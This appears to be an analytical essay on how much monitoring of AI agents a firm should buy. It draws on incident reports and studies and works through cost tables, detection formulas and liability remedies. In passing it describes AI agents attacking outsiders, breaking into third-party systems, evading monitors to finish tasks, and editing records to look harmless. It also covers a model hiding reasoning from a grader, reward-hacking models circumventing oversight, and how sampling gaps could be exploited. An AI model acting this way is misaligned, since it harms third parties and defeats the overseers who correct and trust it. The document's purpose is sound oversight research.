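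Eagerness explains more of Mythos 5's behaviour. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in UK AISI's 100 exercises, the explanation in its reasoning was usually a practical obstacle. In the reasoning of newer Claude models, the explanation was usually that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. OpenAI's internal agents show the same eagerness, and by March 2026 the company had found no sabotage or scheming among them.

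An agent can also cause harm because it cannot abandon a task. During a cybersecurity exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but faulty test software prevented it from stopping. The agent went on to break into a third party's system and tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that tasks can be solved before they run a test.

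These causes can overlap. Some of OpenAI's internal agents tried to get around monitors, apparently to finish what a user had asked for. An agent with no secret long-term goal may still have a reason to hide something if a monitor blocks a step it needs to finish the task. The second premise is therefore more plausible when observation interferes with the work than when a monitor only reads a stored trace later.

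### Signs outside the gap

The third premise depends on how many other records the agent's actions leave. UK AISI discovered its incident because staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, and stored transcripts let it reconstruct them months later. Network logs, a damaged database or a complaint from the victim may still expose an agent that misbehaves in a task no monitor reads.

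Mythos 5 tried to mislead outsiders in the UK incident. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that when people publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The project's maintainer had far less information than UK AISI, which had the agent's full trace.

A full trace does not always show that a model intends to hide its actions. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but left that reasoning out of its written scratchpad. Anthropic found the episode, but a firm that uses a finished model usually can't inspect its internal activity and would have had only the scratchpad.

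The trace can also mislead a monitor when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to believe that its targets were simulated. In the UK incident, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human developers use them. In Anthropic's incident, the model labelled only about 1% of the evidence it saw as a sign of the real internet, while separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence one piece at a time judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

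Anthropic then tested new monitors, which read the model's reasoning, on the records of its incidents. They caught every incident except the Mythos 5 attack, which they missed because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Reading more traces would not prevent this kind of miss if the monitor accepts the agent's explanation. A monitor that checks the target independently may help more.

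### What training removes and what it can teach

In UK AISI's 100 exercises, the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider varied widely:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

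The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, which suggests that training can remove the behaviour. But they also suspected an alignment test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to work they consider real. The rate rose across the three OpenAI models, but Astra was usually convinced that its tools were simulated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Opus 5.5's zero comes from 300 runs, three of each exercise. By the 3/n rule, its true rate could be as high as 1% if all the runs were independent, or 3% if repeating an exercise added no information.

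The result also depends on the test. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic based on its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In other tests, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

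Faulty training can also create this tendency. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the resulting model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The model before this training and the released models that Anthropic tested misbehaved less. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to treat monitoring as an obstacle without anyone training it to deceive.

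Penalising an agent when it is caught misbehaving may not solve the problem, because it can learn to avoid getting caught. The same can happen when its reasoning is penalised. When Anthropic added monitoring to its training environments after the July incidents, it modified the monitor to avoid teaching models to evade it.

Testing before release may not find a model's remaining tendency to misbehave. In one exercise, Anthropic's alignment assessment failed to detect a model that staff had deliberately misaligned, because the model misbehaved only in situations that neither the tests nor the company's current internal use produced. Such a model could pass every test and start misbehaving once it has a new tool. In the exercise, monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred.

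### Missing coverage as a fixed loss

Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview said that missing coverage was probably more like "a fixed reduction in classifier recall" than a weakness the model would exploit. Recall is another name for detection power, d. If u is the share of bad tasks that fall in uncovered work:

chance of catching a bad task = (1 − u) × d

Suppose monitors read 90% of the firm's work and d is 0.9. If bad tasks are equally common in read and unread work, u is 10%. If the agent chooses unread work for its misconduct, u is higher.

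| Share of bad tasks in uncovered work (u) | Chance of catching one bad task | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% |
| 90% | 9% | 38% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows the fixed loss that Anthropic describes, which makes detection slightly worse, though monitors still catch repeated misconduct. In the last row, monitors still read 90% of the work but catch no misconduct.

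Anthropic expected something like the first row mainly because Mythos Preview seemed unable to identify the gaps. When staff asked it and earlier models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, none mentioned the ones Anthropic was concerned about. Anthropic also thought the model was unlikely to exploit them competently unless its prompt contained the details. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model might withhold a weakness in order to exploit it later, and an agent might discover one by trial and error during a long task even if it could not guess it beforehand.

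METR's attacks on one of the monitors show how much such knowledge could matter. The monitor's detection rate was about zero against the best strategy that a person devised. Attacks written by a model were much less successful. These attacks fell into 15 groups that differed in how much the model knew about that strategy, and the monitor did well against 14 of them. Even with some help, models at that time were apparently much worse than an expert at exploiting the weakness.

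Anthropic also argued that a model that attacked at all would probably do so repeatedly, which would give monitors several chances. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks each one independently with probability p. Exactly one attack is most likely when p is 1/n, and its probability is then:

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of exactly one attack approaches 37% as n grows. Anthropic concludes that even a model with this ideal rate, which averages one attack, would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice. The combined chance of those outcomes is about 63%, but 37 percentage points of that is the chance of never attacking. Among models with this rate that attack at all, about 58% would attack only once. Repetition is much more likely if the model attacks more readily. With an average of three attacks, only about 16% of the models that attack would stop at one.

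The fixed-loss claim fails if the agent learns where the gaps are and has a reason to use them. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection relies significantly on obscurity. That protection would be weaker if an outsider or an earlier Claude model had planted instructions in the training data about the gaps, though Anthropic considered this very unlikely. It could also weaken over time as more people write about the monitoring and more capable models infer what earlier ones missed.

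All the cybersecurity incidents that contributed to Anthropic's higher risk rating in August happened in traffic that its main monitor sampled at 0.2%, so u was close to 100% for these incidents. (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low.) Anthropic had assigned the models hacking exercises in this traffic, without the usual safeguards, so the models had not chosen to work there. Because the dangerous work was also thinly monitored, average coverage greatly overstated the chance of detection, even though no agent had exploited the gap in monitoring.

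The incidents don't refute Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit gaps, since Mythos Preview was not one of the four models involved and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight. They don't confirm the claim either, because they did not test whether a model that knew about a gap would use it. Anthropic has also admitted that in July it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, which is a reason to be cautious about any conclusion drawn from the models' reasoning.

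A firm could test the fixed-loss claim by randomly sampling stored traces from covered and uncovered work of the same kind and comparing the bad-task rates. Comparing different kinds of work would be misleading, because one kind may be more dangerous. If 332 human inspections of the uncovered work, costing $6,640, found nothing, the firm could rule out a bad-task rate of 1% there with 95% confidence. That rate is ten times the firm's average, and the sample could not rule out a smaller difference.

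### Publishing the rate and protecting the gaps

When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, a commenter asked whether publishing the figure might help models evade monitoring. The commenter acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model might assume everything was monitored anyway. An OpenAI researcher replied that other developers seemed to be doing less monitoring, so it was more important to make the practice an industry norm.

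Publishing the audit rate also helps with deterrence, since a rate can't discourage an agent that doesn't know or expect it. If the firm says that it inspects a random 11% of all tasks, every shortcut carries a 10% chance of getting caught, and the agent can use the information only to weigh that risk. But if the firm says that it inspects only payment tasks, the agent learns that shortcuts elsewhere are safe. As in Lazear's speeding example, announcing which tasks are inspected may still be worthwhile when the budget is too small to deter shortcuts everywhere.

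OpenAI disclosed that the unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom or local set-ups. An agent that knew this and recognised such a set-up could conclude that the monitor was probably absent. The damage is limited because the gap is small. At the invented firm, 0.1% is ten tasks a day, which could do at most $50,000 of harm a day at the usual $5,000 each.

Anthropic published sampling rates for different kinds of traffic but withheld its specific weaknesses to keep them out of search results and future training data. In a ten-action task, the prompt-reading monitor will very probably read at least one action at the 25% rate, but has only a 2% chance of doing so at the 0.2% rate. An agent that knew which rate applied to its work could therefore tell that misconduct was much less likely to be observed at the lower rate, even without knowing the withheld weaknesses.

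Keeping gaps in observation secret works only until someone leaks or infers them, and it prevents outsiders from judging how serious they are. While a developer repairs the gaps, it can give evaluators the details in confidence, as Anthropic planned to do with some external reviewers. It can also replace predictable gaps with random checks at a rate high enough to matter. It could then safely publish that rate, as long as it kept secret which work would be checked until that work was finished.

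Announcing which systems are monitored may have little effect on current agents, judging by how weakly models responded when told their reasoning was being monitored. It could have more effect on the employees who decide where agents run. If they know that custom set-ups are unmonitored, they can move sensitive work to a monitored system, or exploit the lack of monitoring themselves.

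## How much observation to buy

Observation is worth buying as long as the next dollar spent on it prevents more than a dollar of harm. That harm includes faults that inspections catch, faults that the prospect of inspection deters, and losses the firm avoids by learning sooner that q has changed.

### The invented firm's budget

The firm's best arrangement so far costs about $3,580 a day: $1,000 for a monitor to read all 10,000 tasks at an assumed ten cents each, and $2,580 for people to read the 129 it flags. Nine of the flagged tasks are bad, and people recognise 8.1 of them on average, which prevents about $40,500 of harm. Having people inspect every task would cost $200,000 and prevent only $4,500 more harm.

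The firm could then pay for a second reading of the roughly 120 flagged tasks that the first reader cleared, which still contain 0.9 bad tasks on average. This costs $2,400 and prevents $4,050 in expected losses if the second reader catches 90% of what the first one missed. It breaks even if the second reader catches 53%. A third reading would cost the same and prevent only about $400 in losses.

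Deterrence may add to the benefit. If the monitor flags 90% of shortcuts and people recognise 90% of those, a shortcut has an 81% chance of being caught. That is enough to make it unprofitable even when the penalty is only a quarter of the gain. If four more tasks would go bad each day without the monitor, deterring them prevents another $20,000 of harm a day. The firm can't count faults that never happened, so to estimate how many the monitor deters, it would have to compare similar agents under different audit rates.

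Random inspections of unflagged work are worth buying mainly for what the firm learns from them. In the earlier example, an update that made agents misread dates did $475,000 of harm a day. If the monitor doesn't notice and customers take 30 days to complain, the firm loses about $14 million. Twenty random inspections a day cost $400 and would find the fault after about six days on average, saving $11.4 million. They are worth buying if such a failure happens at least once every 78 years. Another twenty a day would shorten the average delay to a little over three days, and are worth buying if the failure happens at least once every nine years.

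These sums treat each task's harm as separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) allows for errors that spread, as when an agent's invented figure ends up in later reports. With H for the expected harm from one unreviewed task and β for how strongly errors spread:

average cost per task = a × c + (1 − a) × H × (1 + β × (1 − a))

If errors don't spread, β is zero, and the cheapest choice is to review everything when H is greater than c and nothing when H is smaller. If errors do spread, reviewing some of the work can be cheapest. At the firm, H is $5 and a human review costs $20. With human review alone, the firm should review nothing if β is 1.5 or less, but half of all tasks if β is 3. A β of 3 means that a bad task does four times as much harm when nobody reviews anything. The formula assumes that a review catches every fault.

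### What sets the limit

Most of the human reading goes on false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is:

q × d ÷ (q × d + (1 − q) × f)

At the firm, 7% of flags are correct. If its agents improve and q falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, fewer than 1% of flags will be correct, even though the monitor is no worse.

The next table changes one or two of the firm's values at a time. When people can't read every flagged task, they read a random selection of them.

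| What changes | Flags a day | Total cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 129 | $3,580 | $40,500 | $36,920 |
| A bad task does $500 of harm | 129 | $3,580 | $4,050 | $470 |
| A bad task does $50,000 of harm | 129 | $3,580 | $405,000 | $401,420 |
| The false-alarm rate is 0.1% | 19 | $1,380 | $40,500 | $39,120 |
| The false-alarm rate is 12% | 1,208 | $25,160 | $40,500 | $15,340 |
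| People can read only 50 tasks | 129 | $2,000 | $15,710 | $13,710 |
| The false-alarm rate is 12% and people can read only 129 tasks | 1,208 | $3,580 | $4,330 | $750 |

The monitor is worth buying once a bad task does more than about $440 of harm. Above that, greater harm has little effect on how much observation is worth buying. Having people also read the unflagged tasks becomes worthwhile only when a bad task does about $219,000 of harm.

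The main limit is usually how many flagged tasks people can read. Reading one costs $20 and prevents about $314 of harm, so a firm that can read only 50 should find more readers before it buys anything else. A high false-alarm rate is expensive even with enough readers, and with too few it defeats the purpose of flagging, because readers spend their limited time on false alarms.

Software firms seem to have reached this limit. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in the answer. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, so most lack the basic figure for estimating q.

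A firm can adjust how readily a monitor raises the alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two ways to choose the setting. The firm can maximise detection within a fixed limit on false alarms, or it can put a dollar value on both and maximise the value of detection minus the cost of false alarms. With 200 human readings a day, the first method caps the false-alarm rate at 1.9%. Under the second, each extra percentage point of false alarms costs about $2,000 a day, so it is worthwhile only if it raises detection by at least 4.5 points.

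Some monitors can't meet a limit on false alarms at any setting. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that this happens when a monitor gives its highest score to too many harmless traces. If a monitor gives 3% of good tasks a 10 out of 10, even the strictest setting produces about 300 false alarms a day. The firm would need a second filter or have to read only some of the flags.

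By the second method, a monitor that reads less can be the better purchase. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the AI auditor that checked every action caught 8.7 percentage points more of the unsafe runs than the selective auditor, but its false-alarm rate was 11.8% instead of 5.9%. At the firm's prices, the auditor that checked everything would have to catch 26 points more to justify the additional false alarms. The selective auditor also used 69% fewer tokens. But the test included only 68 safe runs, so the difference in false alarms is about four runs.

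### Whether cheap machine reading makes sampling obsolete

If a monitor can read every task for a few cents, sampling may seem outdated. Full coverage removes the risk that a sample misses rare events, such as the six bad runs among Anthropic's 141,006. It also leaves no unread work for an agent to exploit. OpenAI already comes close to full coverage for internal coding.

Falling prices are another reason for full coverage. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that one index of token prices fell 54% between late May and October, to just under $1 per million tokens. At that price, a monitor can read 100,000 tokens for about ten cents. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a further 39% fall in average model prices in a single month.

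These averages partly reflect customers' switch to cheaper models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of achieving the same benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated factors of 9 to 900, depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is lower partly because they counted the extra tokens that newer models use to reason. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates a factor of roughly five to ten a year.

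If this continued for a year, the cost of the firm's machine reading would fall from $1,000 to between $100 and $200. But its total bill would fall only from $3,580 to about $2,700, because people would still have to read 129 flagged tasks. Even a free monitor would reduce the bill by just 28%. In the survey Kerner describes, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

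As agents become more capable, the firm may need a more capable monitor to recognise their faults, so the price of a fixed level of performance may also be the wrong one to watch. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. A monitor that followed this trend would cost between 30 cents and $1.80 a task after a year, but even a perfect monitor would be worth at most 79 cents a task to the firm if people still checked its flags. Cheaper models that match an older model's scores may also be worse at detecting faults. Epoch AI warns that models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

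The firm also can't count on token prices continuing to fall. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that the rental price of the chips that run their models has risen. If sellers are charging less than their costs, they may have to raise prices later.

Testing agents has become more expensive despite cheaper tokens. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, and that repeating each test eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. Researchers have cut the cost of older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more without much change in how models rank. The best reduction so far for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each question requires a long run.

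These figures overstate the cost of monitoring because they include the cost of the agent's work as well as the cost of checking it. PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which agents reproduce published research, offers a closer comparison. One attempt cost about $400. Grading it cost $66 with a small model and would have cost about $830 with a larger one, or between about a sixth and twice the cost of the attempt.

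Buying more monitors helps less than their number suggests, because they miss many of the same faults. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges:

equivalent number of independent judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

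Nine judges with a ρ of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Both experiments tested judgements of short answers rather than agents' traces. But if nine of the firm's monitors together still missed 5% of faults, the eight extra monitors would cost $8,000 a day and prevent about $2,250 more harm than the first alone, before counting their false alarms.

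The volume of work is also growing quickly. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted 110 million proposed code changes on the software platform GitHub in September, about six times as many as in March. If the firm's work grew sixfold, its monitor would flag about 770 tasks a day. The firm would have to reduce its false-alarm rate from 1.2% to 0.24% to keep flags to the 200 that people can read without catching fewer faults. Token use was 79% higher in November than in October, according to EconoTimes, and this growth raised total spending by 8% despite the lower prices. Some of the extra tokens may come from longer tasks rather than more tasks, but a monitor has to read them too.

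A firm can have a monitor read every trace, instead of a sample, to find the faults the monitor can recognise, at least when traces are cheap to read. The firm still needs people to inspect a random sample of unflagged tasks to estimate what the monitor misses. If the monitor flags more tasks than people can review, the firm has to sample the flagged tasks as well.

### When the calculation breaks down

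The calculation assumes that the firm can still prevent the harm when someone finds the fault. If half the damage happens before anyone reads the flag, the firm's $40,500 benefit falls to about $20,000. If an action deletes a database that has no backup, finding the fault afterwards may prevent nothing, so the monitor has to check the action before it runs.

*ScopeJudge* (2026) tests monitors that check hacking agents' actions before they are carried out. A miss lets a forbidden action go ahead, while a false alarm takes up a person's time and, if it happens often, may lead people to approve actions without checking them. *ScopeJudge* suggests one setting that keeps detection high at low cost, and another that raises detection as far as possible before there are too many false alarms. The second setting suits actions that nobody can undo.

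An average can also hide a loss the firm wouldn't survive. Suppose each task has a one in 100 million chance of doing $50 million of irreversible harm. The expected harm is only 50 cents a task, but at 10,000 tasks a day the firm has a 3.6% chance of such a loss each year. If that loss would bankrupt the firm, it may reasonably pay much more than 50 cents a task to avoid it, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

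The firm couldn't confirm the one-in-100-million rate. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a higher rate would take 300 million clean inspections, or about 82 years of the firm's entire output. After 3,000 clean inspections, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.1%, and the expected harm anywhere from nothing to $50,000 a task. That range is wide enough to justify either inspecting nothing or having people inspect every task. So the firm has to rely on judgement about how such an accident could happen, and on measures that don't require knowing its probability.

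If agents adapt, the firm's own inspections change q and d. Suppose the monitor usually flags nine bad tasks a day and the number falls to four or five. The firm can spend less if the agents have become twice as reliable, but it should spend more if they have learned to make faults that the monitor doesn't recognise, because more than five bad tasks a day would then pass unflagged. A 95% chance of finding at least one of these unflagged tasks would take about 6,000 random human inspections, at a cost of $120,000. Testing the monitor with planted faults would cost much less, but those faults might not include the new kind.

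### Buying limits instead

The firm can also pay to limit what an agent can do. It might let agents prepare payments but not send them, back up data before any deletion, or cut off internet access. Such limits reduce h whether or not anyone finds the fault, so they work even when d is zero or q is unknown.

Suppose the firm restricts the 500 sensitive tasks, which include six of the ten bad ones, and this reduces the harm from each bad task from $5,000 to $500. Without a monitor, the restriction prevents $27,000 of harm a day and is worth up to $54 per sensitive task. If the monitor and human readers already catch 81% of the bad tasks, the restriction prevents $5,130 of additional harm a day and is worth up to about $10 per sensitive task. With the same monitoring, restricting the other 9,500 tasks, which include four bad ones, would be worth up to about 36 cents per task.

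Limits slow good work as well as bad, because an agent that can't send a payment has to wait for a person every time. Observation leaves most good tasks alone and interrupts only those it wrongly flags. Limits therefore make the most sense for a small group of dangerous actions, while observation is better for mistakes that could happen anywhere. The gap between $54 and $10 also shows how much the limit is worth as insurance, since it still works if the firm has overestimated its monitor's detection power.

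Limits can fail too, as when an outside organisation left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. But checking that the network is off takes one test per environment, however many tasks run there, so inspecting a limit takes much less effort than inspecting the work done under it.

A firm can make human review a limit by requiring it for certain actions. The head of CodeRabbit, the company that sponsored the survey, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules or database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit go out without human review, but an engineer who releases risky changes without asking for a review loses this freedom until their record improves.

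### When other people bear the harm

So far the firm has counted all the harm as its own. In practice, much of it may fall on customers or strangers, like the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 attacked. Suppose only 5% of the harm reaches the firm, or $250 per bad task. The monitor and its human readers then save the firm about $2,000 a day and cost $3,580. The firm won't buy them, even though they would save society as a whole $36,920 a day after costs. It will buy them only if it bears at least 9% of the harm.

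Competition makes this worse, because a rival that skips observation can charge less, and customers may not notice the difference for months. Observation costs the firm about 36 cents a task, or 15% of the $2.39 an agent's work might cost.

Making the firm pay for the harm it causes would correct its incentive without requiring a regulator to know c, d or q. But this works only if victims can show that the firm's agent caused the harm. If one victim in twenty can do so and wins full damages, the firm expects to pay only $250 per bad task. A court could award twenty times the damage in the cases that succeed, but a small firm might go bankrupt before paying it. Traces can also become evidence against the firm, which gives it a reason to keep fewer of them unless the law requires it to keep them.

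Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note another gap in existing law: few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or control, and agents with broad instructions often act unpredictably. One remedy they consider is to register every agent to a person or company answerable for everything the agent does. Another is to make agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize. Legal personhood would guarantee victims some compensation, but it would improve inspection only if the firm had to supply the assets and stood to lose them. Insurance could help small firms pay, but Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one agent may make the same mistake in many firms at once, the kind of loss insurers find hardest to spread.

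A regulator could set a mandatory minimum without waiting for a victim, for example by requiring monitors to read 90% of all tasks. Hadfield and Koh expect governments to want minimum standards for training and testing agents, and suggest that work in areas such as law or finance may require a licence. But the firm could cheaply satisfy a rule that only sets how many tasks are read. It could have a monitor read every task and set its threshold for flagging so high that it flags nothing, which would save $2,580 a day in human reading but catch no faults. A uniform minimum would also waste money on work where faults do little harm. If a bad task does only $100 of harm, monitoring costs 36 cents a task and prevents about 8 cents of harm.

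A regulator could avoid the first problem by basing the minimum on the share of planted faults that people recognise. It could avoid the second by applying the rule only to work that can seriously harm outsiders. The EU's logging rules for high-risk systems would help inspectors reconstruct what happened, but they don't set a minimum share of the logs that a firm must read.

Publishing coverage rates is the cheapest of these remedies and the weakest on its own. It helps customers who would suffer from bad work choose a careful supplier, but gives them little reason to pay to protect strangers. Coverage rates can also mislead, since two firms that read every task would both report 100% even if one caught 81% of faults and the other 27%. The share of planted faults that a firm catches is more informative, and courts and insurers could use it too.

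Someone independent has to check the published figure. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thorough and timely testing of what new models can do may cost millions of dollars a year, more than many outside groups can afford. Checking a monitoring system costs much less. With 300 planted faults, an inspector could measure a catch rate of 81% to within about four percentage points, and human review would cost $6,000 even if every fault reached a reader.
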